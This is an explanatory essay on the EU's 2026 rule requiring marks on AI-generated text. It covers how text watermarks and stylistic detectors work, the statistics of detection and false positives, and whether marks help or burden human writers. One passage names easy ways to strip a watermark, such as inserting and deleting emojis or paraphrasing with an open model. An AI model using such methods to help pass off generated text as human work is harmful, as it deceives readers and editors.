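# Would Marking AI Text Raise Trust in Human Writing, and What Happens to Writers Suspected of Using AI?

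## What provenance marks are and what they can show

Provenance marks are signs that a text, image or recording came from an AI system. Some are notices that anybody can read, and others are patterns or data that only software can find. A European Union rule that took effect on 2 August 2026 requires companies offering generative AI in the EU to put such marks on the text, images and audio their systems produce.

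Writers and editors had mostly argued in the abstract about whether marking AI text would make readers trust unmarked text more. The rule has made the question practical. Some people expect that it will, and think writers who choose their own words stand to gain. Others expect marks and detectors to put every writer under suspicion. Within weeks of the rule, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards observed in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026) that fiction writers were vocal about their fear that a misleading mark could wreck their reputations. Both expectations rest on assumptions about what a mark can establish and who can check for it.

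### Watermarks, metadata, labels, detectors and certificates

The debate runs together five devices that work quite differently.

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words a model chooses. Readers cannot see it, and only someone with a secret key can test for it. Because the pattern is in the words themselves, not in hidden characters, it survives copying and pasting.

Signed file metadata is a note attached to a file, with a cryptographic signature that shows who issued it. The usual format is C2PA, an open standard that camera makers also use. Metadata can hold more detail than a watermark, but taking a screenshot or changing the file format is enough to remove it. It hardly works for prose because, as Edwards points out, pasting a paragraph into an email leaves the metadata behind.

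An AI label is a visible notice to readers. EU law requires one for deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), so a poem or a novel would rarely need one. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that even a news article written entirely by a model can appear without a label. Text that a person wrote and a model only tidied, however, may carry an invisible watermark.

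A stylistic detector, such as Pangram or GPTZero, estimates from style alone whether AI wrote a text, without using a key. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives two examples of habits such software can detect: frequent use of the word "quietly", and sentences that deny one thing in order to assert another. These habits seem to come from the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to prefer some answers to others. Older models such as GPT-2, which did not have this training, are harder to detect this way.

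A watermark test checks whether a text matches a secret pattern chosen by one company. Human writing can match it only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how likely that is. A stylistic detector instead measures how closely a text resembles AI writing, and a person's writing may do so for many reasons, including that they have read a lot of AI text. Experiments are needed to find out how often this resemblance leads to a false positive, in which a human text is wrongly identified as AI-written.

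The remaining device is the certificate of human authorship, in which the writer, or an organisation that vouches for the writer, states that a person chose the words. It is the only one of the five that contains a claim about a person, and nobody can tell from the text whether that claim is true.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. After "The capital of Germany is", nearly all the probability is on "Berlin", so the software almost always picks it. After "The weather today was cold and", the words "overcast" and "grey" may be about equally likely, so the software could pick either. This is one reason a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

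A watermark replaces the randomness in a language model's choice of words with numbers computed from a secret key. The software combines the key with the last few words of the text (four in Claude's case, according to Sebastian Raschka, who teaches how to build language models from scratch) to compute numbers that look random to anyone without the key, and uses them to pick the next word. Anyone who has the key and the text can later recompute the numbers at each position and check whether they favour the words that appear there.

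The detector needs neither the user's prompt nor the model's probabilities. Scott Aaronson writes in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that this was the main technical problem to solve. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, devised the scheme in 2022 while working at OpenAI. For each candidate word, the key yields a number r between 0 and 1. The software computes r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives that word, and outputs the word with the largest result.

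Suppose one word has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1. If the likelier word gets r = 0.5, its result is 0.5 to the power 1/0.9, or about 0.46. If the other word gets r = 0.8, its result is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11, so the likelier word is chosen. If it gets r = 0.97, its result is about 0.74, and it is chosen instead. Over many draws, the less likely word is chosen one time in ten, as it would be without a watermark.

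To test a text, the detector looks up r for each word and adds up −ln(1 − r). In prose written without the key, the values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each word adds 1 on average. In watermarked prose they tend to be closer to 1, so the total is higher. Where only one word is possible, the model picks it whatever its r is, so that word provides no evidence of a watermark. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia*, where the next word can only be "Mathematica". Facts, arithmetic and most computer code therefore carry a weaker watermark than loose prose does.

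Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. A key scores the candidate words in a series of knockout rounds, and the software outputs the winner of the final round. OpenAI built its own variant, textGrain. When the key fully determines which word is chosen, the same prompt tends to produce the same answer every time. textGrain avoids this by leaving a measured part of the ordinary randomness in place, but this weakens the watermark, as *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) reports.

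Many people suspect that watermarking makes the writing worse. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, did not see how word choice could carry a detectable signal without affecting the meaning. Aaronson's answer is that there is no original text to damage, because the software was always going to pick one version from many possible ones, each with some probability. The best evidence is Google DeepMind's own test, in which some Gemini users used a watermarking model. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference from everyone else's. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

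Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a crude measure of prose, and averages are little help in judging one adjective in one poem. But a poet who objects to a random draw choosing that adjective is objecting to all AI text, marked or not. Gruber's suspicion has more force against another family of watermarks, which make a favoured set of words more likely and so change what the model tends to write.

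### A hundred word choices

Evidence of a watermark builds up over the course of a text. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a text has a number of places where two words would serve equally well. When the two words are equally probable, Aaronson's rule picks the one with the higher number, so the key determines which word a watermarking model uses at each place. A person who has never seen the key would choose the same word about half the time.

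Raschka illustrates this with three sentences about the weather, 34 words in all, containing seven places where either of two wordings would do, such as "overcast" or "grey", a "light" or "gentle" breeze, and a "cup" or "mug" of tea. Seven two-way choices make 128 possible versions, and the key selects one of them. Someone writing those sentences unaided would produce that version once in 128 times, which is far too often for a match to justify an accusation. At the same density, 100 choices would take nearly 500 words.

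Real text never agrees with the key perfectly, because people edit it and because one word is usually much more likely than the alternatives. The last column of the table is therefore based on the assumption that only 70% of the words agree.

| Two-way choices in the text | Odds that a person matches the key every time | Odds that a person matches it at least 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 6 |
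| 20 | 1 in a million | 1 in 17 |
| 50 | 1 in 10^15 | 1 in 300 |
| 100 | 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 25,000 |

Matching a mark's pattern in 70% of choices is strong evidence of the mark in a page and a half of text, but little evidence in a short note. In 100 choices, a person will match about 50 by chance, give or take 5, so 70 matches would be very unusual. In 20 choices, a person will match about 10, give or take 2, so 14 would not be unusual. Longer texts give stronger evidence because the number of extra matches grows in proportion to length, while chance variation grows only with the square root of length.

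Whoever runs the test must also choose a cut-off. To flag no more than one human-written text in a hundred, the cut-off for 100 choices has to be 63 matches. If later editing reduces a marked text to 60 matches, the result is a false negative, meaning that an AI-written text passes as human. A lower cut-off would catch that text but would also wrongly flag more honest writers.

OpenAI's own measurements also show that detection improves with length. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, with the false-positive rate set at 1%, the company's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. The detector did substantially worse on mathematics. Two hundred tokens is about 150 words, more than most sonnets contain, and the EU's Code of Practice requires a mark only on longer texts,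 according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*.

### What a result can establish

A positive result shows that one company's model was probably involved with the text at some point. It does not identify the user, and it cannot tell a draft from a heavy edit. The toy example makes the reason plain. Suppose a student has Claude write an essay with 100 two-way choices in it and then remakes 50 of them by hand. The 50 untouched words all match the key, about 25 of the new ones match by luck, and the score is 75. Another student writes the essay unaided and asks Claude to rework half of it. That score is 75 too. Luck produces such a score about once in 3.5 million texts, so the detector is right to report Claude's involvement in both cases, and it has no means of telling the two students apart. (True scores would run a little lower, since every changed word also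 disturbs the draws just after it.)

Translation makes it harder to infer authorship from a mark. If a poet writes in Polish and has Claude translate the poem into English, the English text is fully marked because Claude chose every word, though the images and the argument are the poet's own.

Proofreading caused the most alarm in August. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned that communications staff who used Claude only to clean up a press release could leave an AI watermark in it. Anthropic says on its help page that proofread text can carry a mark, and in its longer explanation that a handful of corrections may be too few to register. These statements seem to conflict, but both can be true. When a model copies out a person's sentence, each next word is close to certain, so the key has almost no effect and only the corrections add to the score. Ten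 corrected words among 100 choices would bring the expected score to 55, which nearly one in five unaided writers would reach by chance. Someone who asks for "a light polish" and gets half the sentences back in new words is in the same position as the second student.

The EU rule exempts AI that performs an "assistive function for standard editing". Edwards argues that companies do not have to mark such text but still may. That reading seems right, so writers cannot count on the exemption to keep a mark off their work.

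A negative result establishes much less, and no watermark test can certify that a human wrote a text. Human writing scores near 50, but so does a ChatGPT essay tested with Claude's key or a Claude essay that has been completely rewritten. Each company has its own key and often its own method, so ruling out AI involvement would require every company's detector, and even those would miss text from models that don't mark their output. Anthropic's help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, states that a missing mark does not show that a text is free of AI.

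### From a 2022 proposal to a legal duty

The method predates the rule by four years. Aaronson worked it out at OpenAI in the autumn of 2022, and his colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested it. OpenAI's leaders decided not to use it. By Aaronson's account, they mostly feared that customers would dislike it and switch to a competitor whose model did not mark its text. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an August 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that the tool had been ready for about a year and that the company had debated it for two. OpenAI also publicly worried that marking might hurt people who do not write in English, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it*. The company had also tried a classifier that judged style, but withdrew it in 2023 because it was too inaccurate.

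Google went ahead alone and has marked Gemini's text with SynthID since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. It also released the method as open-source software. Other companies still had the same reason to hold back as OpenAI, since the first to mark its text risked losing customers to those that did not. Aaronson calls this a collective-action problem and had hoped a law would solve it.

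The law that did so is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. It requires providers to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", by means that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". That last condition matters because no text watermark withstands a determined rewrite. A voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the European Commission in June 2026, sets out how to comply. It also requires companies to forbid users, in their terms of service, from removing the marks. About 190 organisations have signed it. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

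Anthropic announced on 11 August 2026 that new Claude models would mark their text, and published a longer explanation on 14 August. It said it applied the marks worldwide because it had no durable way to limit them to one region. Some subscribers in other countries objected, and the Australian magazine Information Age reported that a few had cancelled. OpenAI's leaders had feared this reaction, but nobody has published a count of cancellations. The threat to leave is also weaker than it was in 2022, because every large competitor now has the same duty in Europe.

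OpenAI followed on 5 October but took a narrower course, marking text by default only in the EU. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, the company calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

### Who marks text, and who can check, in December 2026

Anthropic's help page now lists text marks for every Claude model, from the old Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. It lists the same marks for nearly all of them, though not Opus 3, when customers use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Google marks most of the text that its models produce. OpenAI marks eligible ChatGPT and Codex text for users in the EU, in a rollout that began in October. Elsewhere, ChatGPT's prose carries no mark by default, and businesses that build on OpenAI's models can switch the watermark on. Meta and Microsoft have also signed the Code, but outsiders can't tell from a signature alone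 which of their products already mark text.

Access to the detectors is far narrower. Anthropic's is in private preview, open on application to regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI admits approved researchers and expert organisations case by case, citing the risk of missed marks and false positives. Google has also tightly restricted who may test for Gemini's mark, which frustrated Aaronson's academic colleagues, who wanted to know whether their students were cheating. Google's open-source release does not help them, because the code cannot detect Gemini's mark without Google's key.

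The Code allows these restrictions. The law firm PLMJ notes that the Code reserves watermark detection in free-form text for specialists, as one of the less reliable techniques. This is reasonable, because a public tool with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag many people once millions had used it. But it is in tension with a study that the European Commission (2026) published in May, which listed ease of verification and ease of interpreting the result among the requirements for any marking technique. On 2 December, the day the grace period ended, Byrne (2026) quoted Aaronson as "gratified" by the law and "disappointed" that the public still had no effective way to check.

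A university can apply to Anthropic for access, and a publisher might argue that it counts as media. Literary agents, prize juries and ordinary readers don't clearly fit any category on either company's list. They can use stylistic detectors today, such as Pangram, which is where Aaronson, who invented a watermarking method for AI text, mainly sends colleagues who ask about their students.

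## The case that marks on AI text would help human writers

People who welcome marks on AI text start from the fact that readers can no longer assume, as they could a few years ago, that a person spent time on a competent page of prose. In *A Silver Lining of Slop*, Stephen Brennan (2026) describes getting partway through an online comment, noticing a phrase typical of a chatbot, and feeling frustrated at the wasted time and angry with whoever was involved. Nolen Royalty (2026), who makes experimental internet projects, explains in *Legibility of Effort* that people use the time someone spent on a thing as a rough guide to whether it deserves their attention, and that language models have broken the usual ways of judging that time.

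Honest writers pay for the damage too. A reader who can't tell their pages from generated ones will be wary of both.

The hope that marks could repair this goes back to 2022, when Aaronson said in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that he wanted to make it much harder to pass off a model's output as a person's. Nearly every harmful use he could think of, from plagiarised term papers to mass propaganda, depended on hiding the model's involvement, so marks would work against most of them.

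Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in August 2026 that marking costs Anthropic almost nothing and that its one practical effect is to let people find out whether a text came from Claude. He thinks it is generally good for people to have more information, and that how they react to it is up to them. He suspects that many objectors simply want to pass off AI writing as their own.

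In *Why AI text watermarks — like Claude’s — are a great tool against slop*, the editor Josh Bernoff lists who would gain from watermarks. Teachers could set written homework with less fear of accusing innocent students. Publishers could reject AI-generated manuscripts and stop asking authors to document how they wrote their books. Online bookstores could turn away AI-generated knock-offs, and writers for hire could prove to clients that they had done the work.

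That last gain does not follow. A publisher who rejects a marked manuscript relies on a positive result, which is good evidence that AI was used. A freelancer who wants to prove to a client that the work is their own must rely on a negative result, which is weak evidence. If marks help honest writers, they must do so indirectly, by changing what readers expect of unmarked text in general. Two ideas from 1970s economics explain how that could work.

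### A market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof asked what happens when sellers know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. His example was used cars. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, or "lemons", so they offer a price that suits the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and don't sell. This lowers the average quality of the cars on sale, so buyers offer less, and more owners drop out.

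In Akerlof's most extreme case, every car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner, so every sale would leave both people better off. Yet no cars are sold at any price. Suppose the going price is p. Only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell. If quality is spread evenly from zero upwards, these cars are worth an average of p/2 to their owners and three quarters of p to buyers, so no buyer will pay p.

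Chris Best, a cofounder of the newsletter platform Substack, made a similar argument about prose. According to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), Best said when announcing a partnership with the detection company Pangram that readers' doubts undermine "trust in authorship" and that platforms rewarding fakery "will create a race to the bottom".

An invented example shows how unmarked AI text could drive out human writers. Suppose readers would pay 100 for an essay by a person and 20 for one by a model. Fifty people write essays, at costs spread evenly from 30 to 90, and models produce another fifty at no cost. If readers can't tell which are which, every essay earns the average value of 60, so the 25 writers whose costs are above 60 stop. People now write only a third of the essays, so the average falls to 47 and only 14 writers continue. The next fall in price leaves six.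 The price then drops to 29 and they stop too, because even the writer with the lowest costs needs 30. Readers would have paid 100 for that writer's essay if they had known a person wrote it.

Now suppose that every generated essay carries a mark and readers can check for it. Unmarked essays earn 100, and all fifty writers stay. They gain without having to prove anything, because readers can now tell their essays from the fifty generated ones.

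In markets where buyers can't judge quality, it is usually the sellers of good products who mark them. Sellers of good cars offer warranties, and firms build up brand names, but nobody volunteers to label a bad car. The EU rule avoids this problem by making the company that builds the model responsible for marking its text, so the person passing off the text has no say in whether it carries a mark. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of a simulated market for AI tools, similarly reports that even a simple badge can help buyers if it reliably flags the bad tools.

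### What effort used to prove

The other idea concerns effort. In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence (1973) asked how employers can identify able applicants when they cannot see ability. Applicants can send a signal, such as a degree, but it works only if it is easier for able applicants to get than for others, because otherwise everyone would get it.

Suppose an editor is choosing between pitches, and a commission is worth 100 units of effort to any writer. Each point of polish on a pitch takes a strong writer 5 units and a weak writer 10. The editor commissions only pitches that reach 11 points. A weak writer would need 110 units to get there and doesn't try, while a strong writer needs only 55 and does. Economists call this a separating outcome, because the editor can tell the two kinds of writer apart.

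If a chatbot then lets anyone add a point of polish at a cost of 1, both writers clear the bar easily. Raising the bar doesn't help, because both writers would find any given bar worth clearing, or neither would. In this pooling outcome, the editor learns nothing from polish. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies that boast about their AI: investors can't learn from a convincing account once it costs the same whether or not it is true.

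A mark would let an editor disregard polish that came from a chatbot, even though the chatbot would be no more expensive to use. The editor could again tell from the remaining pitches who had made the effort.

### Evidence from cover letters

The best measurements of this loss come from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers bid with a price and a short written proposal.

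In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs there. They used a language model to rate how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to see how long the freelancer had spent on it. Before chatbots became common, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring was useful to employers because it reflected effort, which predicted whether the freelancer would finish the job. Once chatbots had spread, employers valued tailoring far less, and it no longer predicted who would finish.

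To estimate how this could affect hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before chatbots, then removed the information in the proposals. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fall by 5%. More able freelancers tend to charge more, and without informative proposals they can't show employers why. Their profiles don't help much, since reputation and other visible details account for only about 3% of the differences in ability.

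These figures come from a simulated market in which employers learn nothing from proposals, so they are closer to a worst case than to a measurement of what happened. Employers lose almost nothing in this market, because lower wages make up for weaker hires. This is awkward for supporters of marking, since employers would have to check for marks while able freelancers bear the loss. Publishers have more reason to check, because they sell the prose itself.

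Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an actual change on the same site. In April 2023 Freelancer.com gave paying members a button that wrote a tailored cover letter, and employers could not see who had used it. The data cover 5.8 million bids between January and September that year. After the launch, the link between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the employer got in touch weakened by 52%, even though the tool wrote only about one letter in six.

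Letters written without the tool also lost value. The link weakened by 36% for them and by 70% for letters written with the tool. Some letters in the first group were probably written with ChatGPT, so the 36% doesn't cleanly measure what unassisted writers lost. Still, it fits the lemons argument that employers who can't tell which letters are generated trust every letter less. The gap between the two figures suggests that employers recognised some of the generated letters and discounted those more heavily. A reliable mark might shift more of the discount onto generated letters.

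Employers turned instead to freelancers' reputation scores, which counted for 22% more than before in deciding whom to contact. Cui and colleagues note that this may favour established workers over newcomers. If editors react the same way, they will favour writers they already know, and unpublished writers will have the most to gain from trustworthy marks.

Galdin and Silbert's simulation produced wage losses, but Cui and colleagues found no change in wages, hiring or job completion in the five months after the launch, a result they call preliminary. Neither study observed a market where AI text was marked, so they are evidence of the problem but only indirect evidence for marks as a remedy. Cover letters also differ from literature, because an employer reads a letter to learn about the coder, while a reader of poems wants the poem itself.

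### Standing out at a higher price

Strong writers may still be able to stand out without marks, but with more effort. Vaccari (2026) derives this result in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, using a theoretical model in which AI saves effort for everyone and saves weaker applicants the most.

In the example of the editor's pitches, suppose AI lowers the cost of a point of polish to 4 for the weak writer and 3 for the strong one. The weak writer can now add up to 25 points without losing on a commission worth 100, so the editor has to raise the bar to 26 to keep weak pitches out. Meeting that bar costs the strong writer 78. The strong writer's gain falls from 45 to 22 even though each point costs less, and the editor learns no more from 26 points than from 11 before. If standing out costs strong writers more than it earns them, they stop trying and the outcome is pooling.

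Vaccari also considers evidence that AI can't easily supply, such as a supervised work trial. Able applicants do best to rely on the trial first and add polish only if it is too short to distinguish them from weaker applicants. But longer trials don't always leave employers better informed, because an AI company that expects them may find it more profitable to sell to weaker applicants, and can end up helping them look like able ones.

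The model assumes that nobody can see who used AI. Vaccari notes that if people could, how an applicant produced a letter would itself become a signal. A dependable mark would make AI use visible. The editor would see that the weak writer's 26 points came from marked text and disregard them, and the bar could return to 11.

### When passing off AI text pays

Marks could also reduce the number of people who try. A simple sum shows how, though its numbers are only illustrative.

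A writer gains P if readers believe the work is unassisted. Someone who passes off AI text as their own also gains P if nobody notices, but anyone caught gets nothing and suffers a penalty F, such as a cancelled contract or a damaged reputation. If the chance of getting caught is d, passing off AI text yields P − d(P + F) on average. Writing unaided yields P − w, where w is the value of the time and effort spent. Passing off AI text therefore yields more only if w is greater than d(P + F).

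Let P be 100 and F be 50, and take a writer for whom unaided work costs 60.

| Chance of getting caught | Passing off earns | Writing unaided earns | Passing off pays if unaided writing costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| 40% | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 60% | 10 | 40 | 90 |

This writer uses the chatbot if the chance of detection is 20% but does the work if it is 60%. Even imperfect detection can change the decision, which is why supporters of marking are not much troubled that marks can be removed.

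The deterrent is weaker for people who would never write unaided, such as the operators of a site that publishes hundreds of generated books. Their only alternative to passing off AI text as human writing is to publish nothing, so with these numbers they carry on until the chance of getting caught exceeds two thirds. If they have no reputation to lose, F is zero and only certain detection would deter them. A bookstore can still filter out their books, but it can't expect them to stop submitting more.

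Removing the mark lowers d, and how much that matters depends on how hard removal is. Aaronson lists several easy methods, including asking a model to put emojis between the words and then deleting them, and having an openly available model paraphrase the text. Bernoff's argument that someone would have to rewrite the whole text, and might as well have written it in the first place, is therefore too strong.

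Supporters' better argument is that few people will bother to evade detection. In Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), Aaronson says that most academic cheaters are "pretty low effort", since otherwise they would do the work. Mowshowitz points out that anyone could use Pangram to keep revising a generated text until it was rated human, yet he says almost nobody does, and people get caught. However, he wouldn't notice those who do it successfully, because they don't get caught.

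Mowshowitz worries most that a determined cheat could strip the mark and then cite its absence as a defence. He answers that stripping a mark shows intent, which makes the offence worse, and that stylistic detectors and attentive readers would often still recognise the text as AI-written.

### What the argument takes for granted

All of this depends on most AI text in circulation carrying a detectable mark. In the essay market above, marks on 80% of the generated essays would keep about 46 of the fifty writers in business, at a price of 86. Marks on half of them would keep only 25, at a price of 60. Those figures assume that people who generate essays don't switch to unmarked models, and some would. ChatGPT's text carries no mark by default outside the EU, and anyone with a good enough computer can run an open model that doesn't mark its output.

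Someone must also be able to check for the mark. When Mowshowitz and Aaronson welcomed Claude's watermark in August, both expected that anyone would be able to test for it, and Bernoff expected tools like Pangram to gain access. As of December, Anthropic's detector is still in private preview, so the mark doesn't improve a literary agent's chance of catching a generated manuscript unless the agent has access.

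False positives harm the people accused and also weaken deterrence. If a share f of honest writers get flagged and suffer the same loss and penalty, honest work earns less, and passing off AI text as human pays whenever w is greater than (d − f)(P + F). With d at 60%, a false-positive rate of 1% lowers the threshold only from 90 to 88.5, but a rate of 10% lowers it to 75. If the test flagged honest and dishonest writers equally often, it would deter nobody.

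Watermarks have an advantage here because their designers can often guarantee a low false-positive rate, which is hard to do for detectors that work from style (*From Forensics to Ecosystems*, 2026). But the guarantee covers only whether the mark is present. An editor who treats every mark as proof of cheating will also penalise a poet who used Claude to translate her own work, and she counts towards f in the sum.

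Finally, marks help human writers only if readers and those who pay writers care where a text came from. On the large platforms, payment mostly doesn't depend on it. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) reports that YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI content but says disclosure limits neither their audience nor their earnings, and that Spotify does not rank music lower for responsible disclosure. Labelled and unlabelled work compete for the same clicks at the same rates, so a label there changes little for people who work by hand.

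In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson suggests why readers of poems might care more whether a person wrote them. He never wanted to frame the poems and pictures he got from AI, however good they were, because he could always refresh the page and get a thousand others as good. A person who publishes a poem has settled on that one and has a limited life in which to write others. In the essay market, readers with this preference would pay 100 for a human essay and 20 for an AI one. Readers without it would pay the same for both, and marks would not help the writers.

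## The case that marks would burden honest writers

Some of the angriest objections to Claude's watermark came from people who say they never let AI write for them. Michael Lopp, who writes books about managing engineers, says in Rands in Repose's *RIP Claude* (2026) that he wrote all of a forthcoming book himself and used Claude for editing, research and sorting data. He didn't mind Claude marking the code it produced for him, since he doesn't claim to have written that. But he called marking his prose "aggressively writer-hostile" and prepared to cancel his subscription.

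A test that found a mark in Lopp's book would be correct, because Claude did work on it. He fears what readers would conclude. Other critics object to the secrecy of the test, to the view of language behind it, or to anyone caring who wrote a text. Some of their complaints apply to watermarks and some to stylistic detectors, but people arguing in August often treated the two as the same.

### Writers who let AI polish their work

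Lopp lists proofreading, translation, summary and critique among the uses that could leave a mark. He includes critique because a writer might paste a sentence of Claude's comments into the draft. John Gruber warned in his main essay on the subject, Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, that anyone who has Claude proofread their prose now risks a positive result for the whole text. Gruber also quotes Jeff Gamet, who writes without AI but wondered whether one of his posts would test positive because he had copied a passage from Anthropic's website into it.

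Gamet has little to fear, because only the words that Claude chose can carry the mark. At the density of Raschka's weather example, a 1,000-word post contains about 200 two-way choices, 20 of them in a 100-word quotation from Claude. The post would have about 110 matches, compared with the 100 expected by chance, and one unaided writer in eleven would score at least as high. Someone who tested the quotation separately would find the mark, which would be correct because Claude wrote those words.

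For proofreading, Mowshowitz suggests a simple precaution: let Claude find the errors and type the corrections yourself.

Anthropic's reassurance that light edits may not register applies less to longer texts. If Claude rewords one choice in twenty, it adds too few matches to notice in a press release. But an 80,000-word book contains about 16,000 choices, so the same editing adds 400 matches to the usual 8,000. Chance typically moves that total by only about 63, so fewer than one unaided book in a billion would score so high. Correcting a misspelling adds no matches, because only one spelling is right, but an author who accepts a better phrase or two on every page should expect a positive result.

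The same score would show that Claude wrote little of the book. Its 8,400 matches in 16,000 choices are 52.5%, or 2.5 points above chance, and doubling that gives 5%, the share of choices Claude made. A detector that reported this share would protect authors like Lopp. But Anthropic describes its test as estimating how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text, and for this book that likelihood would be close to 100%.

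Translation is a harder case, because the mark is strong even when the writer did nearly all the work. In Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, a philosopher imagines a scientist who asks Claude to put hard-won ideas into fluent English. The scientist's paper would carry the same mark as a list of stale productivity tips that Claude wrote alone. The worry predates the EU rule. In 2024 a reader of Language Log described a colleague, a science professor who speaks fluent but not native English and had more time for real work because ChatGPT drafted routine emails.

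James Padolsey, whom Gruber quotes, thinks marking is wrong in principle. He argues that nobody treats a sum differently because a calculator did it, and that nobody minds a spellchecker. He also expects marks to put ordinary users under suspicion while determined cheats rewrite their text to avoid detection. This second objection has some force, though he ignores cheats who won't bother to rewrite. The calculator comparison is weaker because a sum comes out the same whoever does it. Two people will phrase the same thought differently, which is one reason readers ask who wrote something.

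Readers disagree about whether it is acceptable to polish writing with AI. Under Lopp's post, one commenter compared a creative work with any amount of AI in it to watered-down beer, which nobody wants however little water it contains. Another advised Lopp to go back to a human editor. A mark on a book proofread with AI would give both commenters the information they want.

Other people draw the line according to what AI replaced. A writer in Daily Maverick (2026) objects to presenting opinions or expertise that AI supplied, and cares about this far more than whether a detector rates a paragraph 42% AI. The Monash philosopher would ask whose ideas and values drive the writing, which no mark can measure. That question suits a scientific paper better than a poem, whose ideas are hard to separate from its words, so a poet who accepts Claude's phrasing has handed over more of the work than a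 scientist who does.

A stylistic detector would treat several of these writers differently than a watermark would. Mowshowitz agrees with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Pangram has one advantage over a watermark because it is good at not flagging human text that AI changed only slightly.

| What the writer did | Watermark test | Stylistic detector |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote every word unaided | Positive only by chance, at a rate the tester can set | Positive if the style resembles AI writing |
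| Had Claude find errors, then fixed them by hand | Same as for unaided writing | Same as for unaided writing |
| Accepted Claude's wording for one choice in twenty | Usually negative for a page, positive for a book | Usually the same as for unaided writing |
| Had Claude translate the whole text | Positive, unless the text is short | Depends on how far the translation reads like AI prose |
| Quoted a marked passage in a longer text | Positive for the passage, usually negative for the whole | Depends on the style of the passage |

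### Snap judgements and demands for proof

Todd Carpenter, who heads NISO, a US standards body for libraries and publishers, worries more about the people who will read the results than about the tests. In The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, he lists the AI tools that a complete disclosure for his own article would include: Apple's dictation, two correction tools in Microsoft Word, Claude for checking facts and criticising the draft, and Gemini for a search. None of them wrote the article. But he expects people to judge texts by a yes-or-no flag that leaves out why the writer used AI, just as they judge papers by the journal and graduates by the university.

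The harm depends on whom the test flags. The newsletter writer kingcnut gives an example for stylistic detectors in which 100 of 10,000 texts are AI-written. A detector that catches 99% of AI texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones will flag 99 AI texts and 495 human ones, so only one in six flagged texts is AI-written.

A watermark test would wrongly flag far fewer unaided writers. With 100 choices in each text and a cut-off of 70 matches, it wrongly flags one human text in 25,000, so it would probably flag none of the 9,900 here. But if 500 of those 9,900 people had Claude reword half of their choices, perhaps because English is their second language, the test would flag about 470 of them, along with the 100 generated texts. Claude would have been involved in all 570, but an editor who concluded that it had written them all would be wrong about more than four in five.

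The numbers are invented, but they help separate the complaints of people who used no AI from those of people who used some. People who used no AI have most to fear from stylistic detectors. A reader of Aaronson's blog ran Pangram on a children's book by the reader's wife. The ratings varied widely from chapter to chapter, and Pangram rated the first chapter entirely AI. The reader feared that a literary agent would stop there. Watermarks mostly threaten people who used AI for part of the work.

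In kingcnut's example, a detector catches nearly all the AI text, yet most of the text it flags is human-written. Defenders of stylistic detectors think critics exaggerate. Brunella Tipismana Urbano, quoted in Owen's (2026) *For now we do live in a world where it is possible*, compares denying that software can detect most AI text to denying that aeroplanes exist. She may be right that software can detect most of it, but honest writers can still be falsely accused.

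Willison (2024) quotes a report on internal OpenAI documents that describes two surveys from April 2023. In one, people worldwide favoured an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69% of ChatGPT users expected the technology to lead to false accusations.

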